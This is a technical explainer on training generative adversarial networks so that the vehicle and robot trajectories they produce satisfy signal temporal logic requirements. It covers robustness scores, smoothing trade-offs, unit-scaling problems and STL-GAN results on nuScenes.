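# Training generative adversarial networks to produce trajectories that satisfy signal temporal logic specifications

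## Trajectory generators and requirements written in temporal logic

A trajectory generator is a neural network that outputs a path, meaning the positions of a car, pedestrian or robot at successive moments. Engineers use these networks to forecast what other road users will do, plan a vehicle's own movements and fill simulations with traffic. A typical generator takes a map of the street and the last two seconds of a car's motion, and outputs candidate paths for the next six seconds. If a parked van juts into the lane ahead, every candidate path should stay in the lane and avoid the van. Most paths from a network trained on recordings of real driving will probably meet both requirements, but ordinary training does not ensure that all of them do.

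Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on a path, including timing, precisely enough for a program to check whether the path meets them. Researchers have combined STL with a type of generator called a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce paths that resemble real driving and follow stated rules.

### How a generative adversarial network learns

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN as a contest between two networks. The generator $G$ takes a latent input $z$, a vector of random numbers from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, and computes a trajectory $s = G(z)$. The computation itself involves no chance: the same $z$ always gives the same trajectory, and all the variety in the output comes from drawing different values of $z$. The discriminator $D$ takes a trajectory and returns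 a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the trajectory came from the data and not from the generator. The two networks share one objective, which $D$ maximises and $G$ minimises:

$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log D(s)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

The first term averages over real trajectories and is highest when $D$ returns 1 for each of them. The second averages over generated trajectories and is highest when $D$ returns 0 for each of them. With natural logarithms, a discriminator that returned 0.9 for every real trajectory and 0.1 for every generated one would give a sum of about −0.21. A discriminator that could not distinguish them and returned 0.5 for everything would give about −1.39.

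Training alternates between the two networks. Goodfellow and colleagues took a batch of latent inputs and a batch of real examples and moved the discriminator's parameters a small step up the gradient of the objective. They then took fresh latent inputs and moved the generator's parameters a small step down the gradient. Only the second term of the objective contains $G$, so the generator learns about the data only through $D$. Early in training, $D$ can reject the generator's crude outputs with near certainty, which makes the second term almost flat and gives the generator little gradient to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same fixed point but gives stronger gradients at the start.

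If both networks could represent any function at all, the mathematics gives the end of the contest. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator returns $p_{\text{data}}(s) / (p_{\text{data}}(s) + p_g(s))$, where $p_g$ is the distribution of generated trajectories. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a measure of the difference between two distributions that equals zero only when they coincide. The generator therefore does best when its trajectories have exactly the distribution of the data, and in no other case.

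This result does not apply to real networks. Goodfellow noted in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that the convergence argument depends on convexity, which is lost when training adjusts the parameters of deep networks instead of the distributions themselves. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still classes alternating gradient steps as a practical method rather than an exact solver of the game. One familiar failure is a generator that maps many latent inputs to nearly the same output, which could mean that every car it generates on a street goes straight on.

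### Conditioning on the scene

Whether a trajectory is realistic depends on the situation, so a trajectory GAN needs the situation as input. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (Mirza and Osindero, 2014) introduced the standard method, which is to feed the extra information to both networks. With $X$ for the scene and the past motion, the generator becomes $G(X, z)$ and the discriminator $D(X, s)$. The discriminator also needs $X$ because it would otherwise accept a natural-looking left turn on a road that has no left turn. One scene allows many futures, and the generator still produces different ones from different values of the latent input $z$.

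Li, Rosman and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Using Generative Adversarial Network*, built such a generator for cars. They trained it on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded driving scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. The network receives the map, two seconds of history and eight random numbers. It outputs a speed $v$ and a steering rate $\omega$ for each half-second of the next six seconds, and a simple motion model, the unicycle, turns these controls into positions $(x, y)$ and a heading $\psi$:

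$$\dot{x} = v\cos\psi, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\psi, \qquad \dot{\psi} = \omega$$

Every path comes out of this model, which imposes a hard constraint that no path can slide sideways or jump. Staying in the lane is not guaranteed in this way, because the network receives the lane's location from the map input but can still output a path that leaves the road.

*Social GAN* (2018) and *Safety-compliant Generative Adversarial Networks for Human Trajectory Forecasting* (2022) take a similar approach to pedestrians. More recent work often uses diffusion models instead, which turn random noise into a sample through many small refinements. For example, *Guiding Neuro-Symbolic Scenario Generation with Spatio-Temporal Logic* (2026) combines a diffusion model of traffic with a logic related to STL.

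### What the objective rewards

Neither term of the GAN objective explicitly represents lanes or vans. The objective penalizes the generator for off-road paths only to the extent that they make its output distinguishable from the data, and this penalty can fail to enforce the rule in two ways.

Some training trajectories may violate the specification. Li and colleagues wrote a rule for cars, roughly "keep near the lane centre, and go slowly if a stop area is close", and found that 80.4% of their training trajectories satisfied it. A generator that reached the theoretical optimum of the GAN objective on those data would break the rule about one time in five. That would be a fault in a network that plans the path of one's own car, but Li and colleagues wanted to predict other drivers, who do sometimes roll past a crossing without slowing. They argued that a predictor should therefore not treat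 traffic rules as hard constraints.

The other shortfall comes from averaging. If the data contain no collisions, and the generator matches them exactly except that one path in a thousand runs through an obstacle, the formula above puts the objective only about 0.0007 above its minimum, compared with 1.39 if generated and real trajectories had nothing in common. Training therefore does little to remove so rare an error, however serious it would be on the road, and trained GANs do violate rules that all their training data obey.

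### Requirements in signal temporal logic

The smallest unit of an STL formula is the predicate, a condition of the form $g(s_t) > 0$, where $g$ is a function of the state $s_t$ at time $t$. For example, "within 1.5 metres of the lane centre" becomes $1.5 - |y| > 0$, where $y$ is the sideways offset in metres. Larger formulas combine predicates with logical connectives and temporal operators. Each temporal operator has an interval $[a,b]$, measured forward from the current time. The table gives the meaning of each operator in the non-strict form used in *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues, 2025). Some authors, including Li and colleagues, write G ("globally") for always and F ("finally") for eventually.

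| Formula | Plain reading | True at time $t$ when |
|---|---|---|
| $g(s) > 0$ | the condition holds now | $g(s_t)$ is positive |
| $\neg\varphi$ | not $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is false at $t$ |
| $\varphi \wedge \psi$ | $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | both are true at $t$ |
| $\varphi \vee \psi$ | $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | at least one is true at $t$ |
| $\Box_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | always: $\varphi$ holds throughout the window | $\varphi$ is true at every time from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
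| $\Diamond_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | eventually: $\varphi$ holds at least once in the window | $\varphi$ is true at some time from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
| $\varphi\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\psi$ | $\varphi$ holds until $\psi$ does, and $\psi$ comes within the window | $\psi$ is true at some $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$, and $\varphi$ is true at every time from $t$ up to but not including $t'$ |

A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula is true at time 0. Implication needs no operator of its own, since "if $\varphi$ then $\psi$" is short for $\neg\varphi \vee \psi$. In this notation the rule of Li and colleagues reads

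$$\Box_{[0,6]}\left(2 - d_{\text{lane}} > 0\right) \;\wedge\; \Box_{[0,6]}\left(10 - d_{\text{stop}} > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; 1 - |v| > 0\right)$$

The formula means that for six seconds the car must stay within 2 metres of the lane centre and, if a stop area lies less than 10 metres ahead, drive below 1 metre per second. Li and colleagues measured $d_{\text{stop}}$ from the car's position at the start of the prediction, so it does not change along the path. A car that starts 9 metres short of a crossing must therefore stay below 1 metre per second for the whole six seconds, while a car that starts 11 metres short may drive over it at any speed.

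Temporal operators can also be nested. In an electronics example from Maler and Ničković's *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, the signal $x$ must always stay below 6 in absolute value, and whenever a trigger fires, $|x|$ must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then remain there for at least 300. The second half of this requirement contains $\Diamond_{[0,600]}\,\Box_{[0,300]}(|x| < 1)$. The 300-unit window can start as late as 600 time units after the trigger, so checking the requirement may take up to 900 time units of signal after the trigger.

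### One formula checked by hand

Return to the parked van, and let it stand 6 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to the right of the lane centre. A generator outputs this five-step trajectory, with one state per second:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward position $x$ (m) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Sideways offset $y$ (m) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Distance to the van $d$ (m) | 6.2 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
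| Forward speed $v$ (m/s) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The specification asks the car to stay in the lane, to keep more than 2 metres from the van, and to drive below 4 metres per second until it has passed the van:

$$\Box_{[0,4]}(1.5 - |y| > 0) \;\wedge\; \Box_{[0,4]}(d - 2 > 0) \;\wedge\; \left((4 - v > 0)\;\mathcal{U}_{[0,4]}\;(x - 6 > 0)\right)$$

The first part, the lane requirement, is true because the values of $1.5 - |y|$ are 1.5, 1.0, 0.3, 1.0 and 1.5, all positive. The second part is true because the values of $d - 2$ are 4.2, 1.6, 0.7, 1.6 and 4.2, also all positive. For the until, the values of $x - 6$ are −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6, which first become positive at 3 seconds (zero does not count). The speed must therefore be below 4 metres per second at 0, 1 and 2 seconds, and it is. The speed of 5 metres per second at the end is allowed because the car has passed the van by then. All three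 parts are true, so the trajectory satisfies the specification.

If the car is instead at an offset of 1.6 metres at the two-second mark, one predicate becomes false, which makes the first "always" and therefore the whole formula false. An offset of 4 metres would give the same result. Because a true-or-false result does not distinguish a small violation from a large one, it is a poor training signal. Work on GANs instead uses a numerical score for the same formulas, called robustness.

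Authors define the operators slightly differently, and the differences can change a result. Maler and Ničković use a strict until, whose first condition need not hold at the starting moment. A car that began at 5 metres per second and slowed to 3 within the first second would satisfy their until and fail the one in the table. The definitions also need a convention for the end of the trajectory. Maler and Ničković require the second condition of an until to come true before the signal ends, and Li and colleagues likewise count an "eventually" as false if nothing in the recorded part of its window fulfils it. Since "always $\varphi$" means the same as "not eventually not $\varphi$", an "always" counts as true if nothing in the recorded part of its window violates it, so a trajectory that stops before the window opens satisfies the requirement automatically. Windows should therefore fit inside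 the generator's horizon.

### Where the logic came from

Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced STL in 2004 as a way to check simulated continuous signals automatically. STL derives from linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Maler (2010) recalls in *Amir Pnueli and the Dawn of Hybrid Systems* that Pnueli won the Turing Award for the idea of specifying behaviour in temporal logic.

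LTL combines statements that are true or false at each step of a sequence, and its operators express order ("next", "until", "eventually") without durations. Later logics attached time intervals to the operators, and STL added predicates over real numbers. LTL has a version for finite sequences as well as infinite ones, and *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) uses the finite version as a training loss for planned paths. For a short trajectory with evenly spaced steps, the intervals are mostly a convenience, since "always within the next two steps" can be written as "now, and next, and next after that". The numerical predicates matter more for training a generator, because a training signal needs a number such as the 0.3 metres to spare in the example above, and treating "in the lane" as only true or false discards that number.

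Training a GAN to satisfy such a formula raises three questions. The first is how to include the formula in training, since the GAN objective has no term for it. The second is how doing so changes the generated trajectories, both in how often they satisfy the formula and in how closely they still resemble the data. The third is what guarantees are possible for a trajectory generated from an untested latent input.

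## Robustness, the number that measures how far a formula is met

Robustness is a real number computed from a trajectory and an STL formula. It is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if the trajectory violates it, and its absolute value is the margin by which it does so. In the parked van example, an offset of 1.6 metres from the lane centre gives a robustness of −0.1, and an offset of 4 metres gives −2.5.

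### Definition and soundness

Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler published the usual definition in 2010. It follows the structure of the formula, so each operator computes its score from the scores of its parts. With $\rho(\varphi,t)$ for the robustness of $\varphi$ at time $t$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(g(s)>0,\;t) &= g(s_t)\\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\;t) &= -\rho(\varphi,t)\\
\rho(\varphi\wedge\psi,\;t) &= \min\left(\rho(\varphi,t),\,\rho(\psi,t)\right)\\
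\rho(\varphi\vee\psi,\;t) &= \max\left(\rho(\varphi,t),\,\rho(\psi,t)\right)\\
\rho(\Box_{[a,b]}\varphi,\;t) &= \min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')\\
\rho(\Diamond_{[a,b]}\varphi,\;t) &= \max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')\\
\rho(\varphi\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\psi,\;t) &= \max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\min\left(\rho(\psi,t'),\;\min_{t\le t''<t'}\rho(\varphi,t'')\right)
\end{aligned}
$$

An "and" is only as well satisfied as its worse part, hence the minimum, and "always" is an "and" over time steps. For an until, the formula considers each moment $t'$ at which $\psi$ might come true, takes the worst margin needed for that moment to count, and then picks the best moment. (A minimum over no time steps counts as $+\infty$.)

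Suppose a car must always stay clear of an obstacle and eventually reach a goal region. Over five time steps, its clearances from the obstacle are 1.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 metres. Its goal margins, the region's radius minus the car's distance from the region's centre, are −3, −2, −1, −0.2 and 0.3 metres. The "always" requirement has robustness 0.1, the smallest clearance, and the "eventually" requirement has robustness 0.3, the largest goal margin. Their conjunction has robustness 0.1, the smaller of the two.

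Giacomarra and colleagues describe robustness as the amount of noise that can be added to a signal before the formula's truth value changes. This is true because a minimum or maximum never changes by more than the largest change among its inputs. In the example, the score stays positive if every predicate value changes by less than 0.1. Both predicates are distances, so every position on the path can shift by less than 10 centimetres and the formula will still be satisfied. A predicate on squared distance would give the same truth values, but its score would not be a distance in metres.

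A score is sound if positive robustness implies satisfaction and negative robustness implies violation. A robustness of exactly zero is inconclusive, because the formula and its negation then both score zero and one of them is true. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, define soundness as $\rho \ge 0$ exactly when the signal satisfies the formula, which cannot hold for both a formula and its negation at zero. They also distinguish this spatial robustness from time robustness, which measures how early or late a trajectory meets its timing requirements. If a car enters the goal region one second after the window closes, its spatial robustness depends on how close it was before the window closed, not on how late it arrived.

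Soundness also requires the numerical definition to match the true-or-false one. Giacomarra and colleagues exclude $t'$ from the interval over which $\varphi$ must hold when they define truth, but include it when they define robustness. On a sampled trajectory where $\varphi$ fails at the step when $\psi$ becomes true, the until formula can therefore be true but have negative robustness.

### From a formula to a gradient

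Training a generator on robustness requires the derivative of the robustness score with respect to every state in the trajectory. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone, 2023) presents stlcg, a toolbox that computes these derivatives using PyTorch, a software library for neural networks.

The toolbox starts from the formula's syntax tree. For the example above, the root is the "and", its two branches are the "always" and the "eventually", and the leaves are the two predicates. Reversing the edges turns the tree into a computation graph, in which numbers flow from the leaves to the root. Each node outputs a robustness trace, which lists the score of its subformula at every time step. The full trace is necessary because in a nested formula such as $\Diamond\Box\varphi$, the outer operator uses the inner score at later times.

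For "always" and "eventually", stlcg works backwards through the trace and stores the values it still needs. Leung and colleagues took this design from recurrent neural networks but replaced the learned weights with a fixed minimum or maximum. For the signal 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 1 and the formula $\Diamond_{[0,2]}(s>0)$, the output is 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 1. The last two windows run past the end of the signal, and stlcg fills the gap by repeating the final value. An "eventually" whose window lies entirely after the signal ends therefore gets the score of the last state, whereas Li and colleagues would count it as false.

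The computation takes one pass through the signal for each "always" or "eventually", and its time grows with the square of the signal's length for each "until". Leung and colleagues proved that the graph's output exactly equals the robustness trace. PyTorch can then apply the chain rule backwards from the score through the trajectory to the generator's weights.

The difficulty is that the gradient depends on only one time step. The derivative of a minimum is 1 with respect to its smallest input and 0 with respect to the others. In the example, the "and" passes the whole derivative to the "always", because 0.1 is less than 0.3, and the "always" passes it to the third time step. The other four clearances and all five goal margins have zero derivative. Updating the generator's weights still moves the whole path, since the same weights produce every step, but the third position alone determines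 the direction of the update. Once that position improves, a different step may become the worst one and determine the next update.

Varnai and Dimarogonas call a related effect the shadowing problem. If two requirements both score −1, improving only one leaves the minimum at −1, so a learning algorithm that makes this change gets no higher score.

### Smoothing the minimum and maximum

The usual remedy replaces the two functions with smooth approximations. *LogiC-Diff*, a recent method for building security properties into AI-controlled physical systems, *LogiC-Diff* (2026), still trains on a smoothed score for this reason. The most common choice is the log-sum-exp:

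$$\widetilde{\max}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\beta x_i},\qquad \widetilde{\min}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-\beta x_i}$$

The positive number $\beta$ controls the sharpness. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) gives the error bounds:

$$\max \;\le\; \widetilde{\max} \;\le\; \max+\frac{\log n}{\beta},\qquad \min-\frac{\log n}{\beta}\;\le\;\widetilde{\min}\;\le\;\min$$

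They hold because the sum in the smooth maximum is at least its largest term and at most $n$ times that term. The error is greatest when all the values are equal.

Smoothing divides the gradient among the inputs, giving larger shares to those closer to the extreme. For the five clearances and $\beta = 10$, the third step receives 95% of the gradient, the fourth receives 5%, and the other three together receive less than 1%. The smoothed "always" scores 0.094, close to the true 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, the shares range from 32% for the third step to 11% for the first, but the score falls to −1.04 even though the path satisfies the requirement. Lowering $\beta$ thus spreads the gradient more evenly but makes the score less accurate. Leung and colleagues suggest changing $\beta$ during training.

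The direction of the error matters more than its size. Suppose a car stops 5 centimetres short of the goal region and stays there for all five steps, so that every goal margin is −0.05. The true robustness of "eventually reach the goal" is −0.05, but with $\beta = 10$ the smoothed score is

$$\frac{1}{10}\log\left(5\,e^{-0.5}\right) = -0.05+\frac{\log 5}{10}\approx +0.11$$

The violation now scores as satisfaction by a margin of 11 centimetres, so a loss that penalises only negative scores would not correct the car's trajectory. The error grows with the length of the window and would reach 0.39 over 50 steps with equal values. A smoothed "always" gives a score that is too low, so it can report a false violation but not false satisfaction. For example, a car that keeps a clearance of 0.05 metres for five steps scores about −0.11, even though it meets the requirement. Negating an operator reverses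 the direction of its error, so a smoothed "not always" can falsely report satisfaction.

The smoothing errors combine in a formula with several operators. At $\beta = 10$, the smoothed conjunction in the example can lie up to 0.16 above the true robustness or 0.23 below it. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) shows how to derive these error intervals for four kinds of smoothing and choose parameters that make them narrow. Since the exact score is just as easy to compute, it can be used to check whether a trajectory satisfies the specification, even when the gradients come from the smoothed score.

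### Alternatives with the correct sign

One repair is to subtract the largest possible error from the smooth maximum. *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) does this for an "or" of two terms by subtracting $\log 2/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ plays the role of $\beta$. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, instead replaced the maximum with a weighted average,

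$$\widetilde{\max}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac{\sum_i x_i\,e^{\beta x_i}}{\sum_i e^{\beta x_i}}$$

which can never exceed the largest value. The table compares these options for an "eventually" with $\beta = 10$.

| Form of the maximum | Five margins of −0.05 | Margins −3, −2, −1, −0.2, 0.3 | Can it exceed the true value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −0.05 | 0.30 | no |
| Log-sum-exp | +0.11 | 0.30 | yes |
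| Log-sum-exp minus $\log 5/\beta$ | −0.05 | 0.14 | no |
| Weighted average | −0.05 | 0.30 | no |

Gilpin and colleagues combined the weighted average with the log-sum-exp minimum, both of which underestimate the exact values. They proved that a positive score then implies satisfaction, provided that negations apply only to predicates, and any STL formula can be written in that form. A negative score doesn't show whether the formula is satisfied. At low $\beta$, raising a margin can also lower the weighted average. With $\beta = 1$ and the goal margins in the table, raising the margin of −3 has this effect because it gives more weight to a poor value. Gradient ascent would therefore push the start of the path away from the goal.

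Gilpin and colleagues compared optimisers on a simulated robot that had to avoid an obstacle, visit a target and reach a goal. Using their score gave an average exact robustness of 0.174, compared with −0.120 for the log-sum-exp score. They tested one scenario, with 20 runs for each of these two scores.

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, objected to the minimum itself, since it ignores everything except the worst value. They first scale all scores to lie between −1 and 1. If all $m$ parts of an "and" have positive scores $\eta_i$, the result is a geometric mean, and otherwise it is an average over the violations alone:

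$$\eta=\begin{cases}\sqrt[m]{\prod_i(1+\eta_i)}-1 & \text{if every } \eta_i>0\\[4pt] \frac{1}{m}\sum_i\min(\eta_i,0) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Scores of 0.2 and 1 combine to 0.55, and two scores of 0.2 combine to 0.2. The exact minimum is 0.2 in both cases. The combined score always has the same sign as exact robustness, and every violated part of the formula receives some gradient. In a test with random disturbances, plans that maximised this score failed 41% of the time, compared with 58% for plans that maximised the log-sum-exp score.

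The averaging that makes the score robust to disturbance also raises the score of an "eventually" formula the longer its condition holds, so a car scores higher for staying at the goal even when the formula requires only a visit. The score also jumps at the boundary of satisfaction. If one part of an "and" scores 1 and the other rises through zero, the result jumps from 0 to 0.41.

Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no "and" operator can be sound in both directions, smooth everywhere and idempotent, meaning that combining equal scores returns the same score. If one of two parts scores 0 and the other is positive, soundness and continuity force the result to be 0, however large the positive part is. So at the point where both are 0, raising either part alone has no first-order effect. For a smooth function, raising both by a small $\varepsilon$ then has no first-order effect either, but idempotence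 requires the result to be $\varepsilon$. The exact minimum is not smooth, and the log-sum-exp is not idempotent and is sound in only one direction.

They also designed a score that is smooth except where two parts tie for the minimum, and tested it on a robot that had to keep returning to two regions. Over 25 runs per setting, the successful runs with this score met the task 20–25% sooner than those with the exact minimum. Without an initial hint about the route, however, the learning algorithm found feasible solutions in 84% of runs with the exact minimum, 60% with the new score and 48% with the arithmetic-geometric mean. The algorithm tried random variations rather than using derivatives of the score, so these results are only indirect evidence about training a GAN by gradient descent.

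Leung and colleagues spread the gradient more simply by replacing "always" with a weighted sum over the window. This gave smoother paths in their planning examples, but it changes the requirement. For example, clearances of 1.2, 0.6, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 have a positive average of 0.6, even though the negative clearance means the car hit the obstacle.

### Metres against metres per second

The minimum and maximum are taken over numbers without regard to their units. Suppose a path leaves the lane by 0.2 metres and exceeds the speed limit by 0.5 metres per second. The conjunction scores −0.5, and the exact gradient goes entirely to the speed. If the engineer writes the lane predicate in centimetres, its score becomes −20 and the gradient goes entirely to the lane. The same trajectories satisfy the formula in either unit, but the choice of unit changes which rule training tries to fix.

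Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. They encountered it in falsification, the search for inputs that make a system break its specification. One of their rules requires a car to exceed 20 kilometres per hour whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The robustness at each moment is $\max(4000-\text{rpm},\ \text{speed}-20)$, which compares values in the thousands with values in the tens. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would make the imbalance sixty times worse. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) describes the scale problem as the main obstacle to finding signals that satisfy several requirements at once, a task closer to that of a trajectory generator.

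In the traffic rule of Li and colleagues, the problem can remove the gradient altogether. The part of the rule about stop areas has a robustness of $\max(d_{\text{stop}}-10,\ 1-|v|)$ at each time step. For a car that starts 9 metres from the stop area and drives at 5 metres per second, this is $\max(-1,-4)=-1$. The maximum is the distance term, which the generator cannot change because $d_{\text{stop}}$ is fixed at the start of the prediction. The speed, which the generator can change, receives no gradient until it falls below 2 metres per second. Smoothing with $\beta = 1$ would give the speed term about 5% of the gradient, and $\beta = 10$ would give it practically none.

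Rescaling also changes the effect of smoothing. Multiplying all predicates by 100 has the same effect on the gradient shares as multiplying $\beta$ by 100, so a $\beta$ that suits metres makes the smoothed function far too sharp in centimetres.

Mehdipour and colleagues recommend dividing each quantity by its range. In their example, a robot's position between 0 and 10 must exceed 5, and its battery level between 0 and 100 must exceed 30. At position 6, the unscaled conjunction scores 1 for every whole battery level from 31 to 100, so the score does not show when the battery is close to its limit. After scaling, the score is 0.1 at a battery level of 80 and 0.01 at a level of 31. Scaling by range is still a choice about priorities, because the range of a speed does not determine how many centimetres of lane departure are as serious as one metre per second of speeding. Zhang and colleagues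 point out that replacing minimum and maximum with other fixed operators, such as multiplication and addition, does not remove the problem. Their own method searches on one subformula at a time and learns which one to pursue, so it never compares the scores directly.

### A formally verified implementation

Errors are easy to make in code that scores nested formulas, and they are hard to notice because training can proceed with a slightly wrong gradient. Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *GradSTL* by defining the smoothed score and its derivative in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Isabelle then generated the code that PyTorch calls during optimisation. The implementation covers the whole language, including until and nested temporal operators, and accepts trajectories with irregular time steps, whereas stlcg assumes even spacing.

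GradSTL uses the log-sum-exp with a parameter $\gamma = 1/\beta$, and Chevallier and colleagues formally verified two theorems about it. The soundness theorem states that a trajectory satisfies the formula if the limit of its score as $\gamma$ approaches zero is positive, and violates the formula if that limit is negative. The derivative theorem states that the code computes the true derivative of the smoothed score for every $\gamma > 0$. Training uses some $\gamma > 0$, so the gradient is correct, but the log-sum-exp still overestimates the maximum, and the sign of the score doesn't guarantee that the trajectory satisfies or violates the formula.

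GradSTL has its own scale problem. To handle irregular time steps, it tracks how far each sample lies from the start of the formula's time window and feeds this offset into the same minimum and maximum operations as the predicate values. For an "always" whose window opens immediately, a sample taken $t$ seconds into the trajectory contributes $\max(-t,\rho)$ before smoothing, except at the end of the window. A car that is 5 metres inside a forbidden area after 2 seconds therefore scores −2 instead of −5, because the maximum selects the time offset, which does not depend on the car's position. At $t=0$ the same violation scores zero, which indicates neither satisfaction nor violation. The soundness theorem still holds, since it concerns only positive and negative values, but the size of the score is no longer a margin in metres.

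In a case study by Chevallier and colleagues, a robot had 50 seconds to collect medicine from a cabinet, take it to a patient's bedside and return to its dock. It had to spend 5 seconds at the cabinet and 5 at the bedside, avoid the furniture and respect a speed limit. The starting path consisted of straight lines between the stops, some of which ran through obstacles, and was sampled at 50 irregular times. They report that the path satisfied the whole formula after 500 steps of Adam, a common gradient-based optimiser. The optimiser adjusted the samples of this single path directly, without a neural network. The result shows that the gradients can repair a given trajectory, which is easier than training a generator whose weights must produce satisfying trajectories for every latent input.

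## Adding a robustness penalty to the generator's loss

The simplest way to include a formula in GAN training is to add a term to the generator's loss. If $\rho$ is the robustness of a generated trajectory, the added term is

$$-w\,\min(0,\rho)$$

where the positive weight $w$ sets its importance. A path that exceeds the lane limit by 0.3 metres adds $0.3w$ to the loss. A path that satisfies the formula adds nothing, however small its margin.

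This robustness penalty makes the formula a soft constraint, because a path that violates it can still lower the total loss if the discriminator accepts the path as real. *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes an earlier version for networks that imitate expert movements, in which a constant sets the trade-off between copying the expert and satisfying the formula. Li and colleagues brought the idea to GANs with STL-GAN, their vehicle predictor.

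### The generator and its loss

Li and colleagues built the generator from an existing network, the multimodal trajectory predictor, and added the latent input to it. The unicycle model then adds up the effects of the predicted speed $v_t$ and steering rate $\omega_t$ over twelve half-second steps:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \Delta t\, v_t\cos\psi_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \Delta t\, v_t\sin\psi_t, \qquad \psi_{t+1} = \psi_t + \Delta t\,\omega_t$$

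Because speed is one of the outputs, a formula can refer to it directly. But the model does not limit how fast the speed changes, so a generated car can brake harder than a real one could.

The penalty's gradient also spreads over time, because each position depends on earlier steering. Suppose a car drives straight along its lane at 10 metres per second and the worst violation occurs only at its last position. Raising the steering rate by 0.01 radians per second in the first half-second moves that position sideways by 27.5 centimetres, while the same change in the eleventh half-second moves it by 2.5 centimetres. The exact robustness score depends on the position at a single time step, but its gradient is nonzero for the steering at nearly all earlier steps and is largest at the start.

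The full generator loss has four terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1-D(X,G(X,z))\right)\right] + w_{\text{MoN}}\min_k \lVert s-\tilde{s}^{\,k}\rVert_2 + w_{\text{BP}}L_{\text{BP}} - w_r\min\left(0,\,\rho(\tilde{s},\tilde{a})\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary adversarial loss. The second compares the recorded path $s$ with several generated paths $\tilde{s}^{\,k}$ for the same scene and penalises only the distance to the closest one. A recording shows one future per scene, so penalising every sample's distance from it would penalise a plausible right turn whenever the real driver went left. The third term is the original predictor's own loss. The last is the robustness penalty, computed from both the path and the controls $\tilde{a}$.

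At each training step, Li and colleagues draw a batch of scenes and latent inputs and update the generator using this loss. They then generate three new paths per scene and give the discriminator the one closest to the recording as the generated example. The discriminator therefore learns from paths that are closer to the recordings than the generator's typical output, whereas standard GAN training would use an arbitrary output. Li and colleagues found that using the closest path worked better in a variant of STL-GAN that also gives the discriminator information about the formula and does not need the penalty.

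The second and fourth terms can conflict. In the 19.6% of training examples that break the lane and stop-area rule, the distance term pulls the closest sample towards a violating path, while the penalty pushes every sample away from violation. Li and colleagues warn that a large $w_r$ can make the generator neglect realistic behaviour that breaks the rule, but do not report the value they used.

### Results on nuScenes

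Li and colleagues trained on about 20,000 trajectories and validated on about 4,000, of which 86% satisfied the rule. They drew three predictions for each validation example and recorded the smallest error. The average error is the distance between the predicted and real positions, averaged over the path, and the final error is that distance at six seconds. The table compares the penalised generator with the same generator trained without the rule.

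| Measure | Without the rule | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, mean (m) | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| Average error, 90th percentile (m) | 5.99 | 6.43 |
| Average error, worst example (m) | 20.07 | 18.58 |
| Final error, mean (m) | 6.33 | 6.77 |
| Final error, 90th percentile (m) | 14.37 | 15.38 |
| Final error, worst example (m) | 45.57 | 43.82 |
| Spread of final positions | 1.11 | 0.67 |

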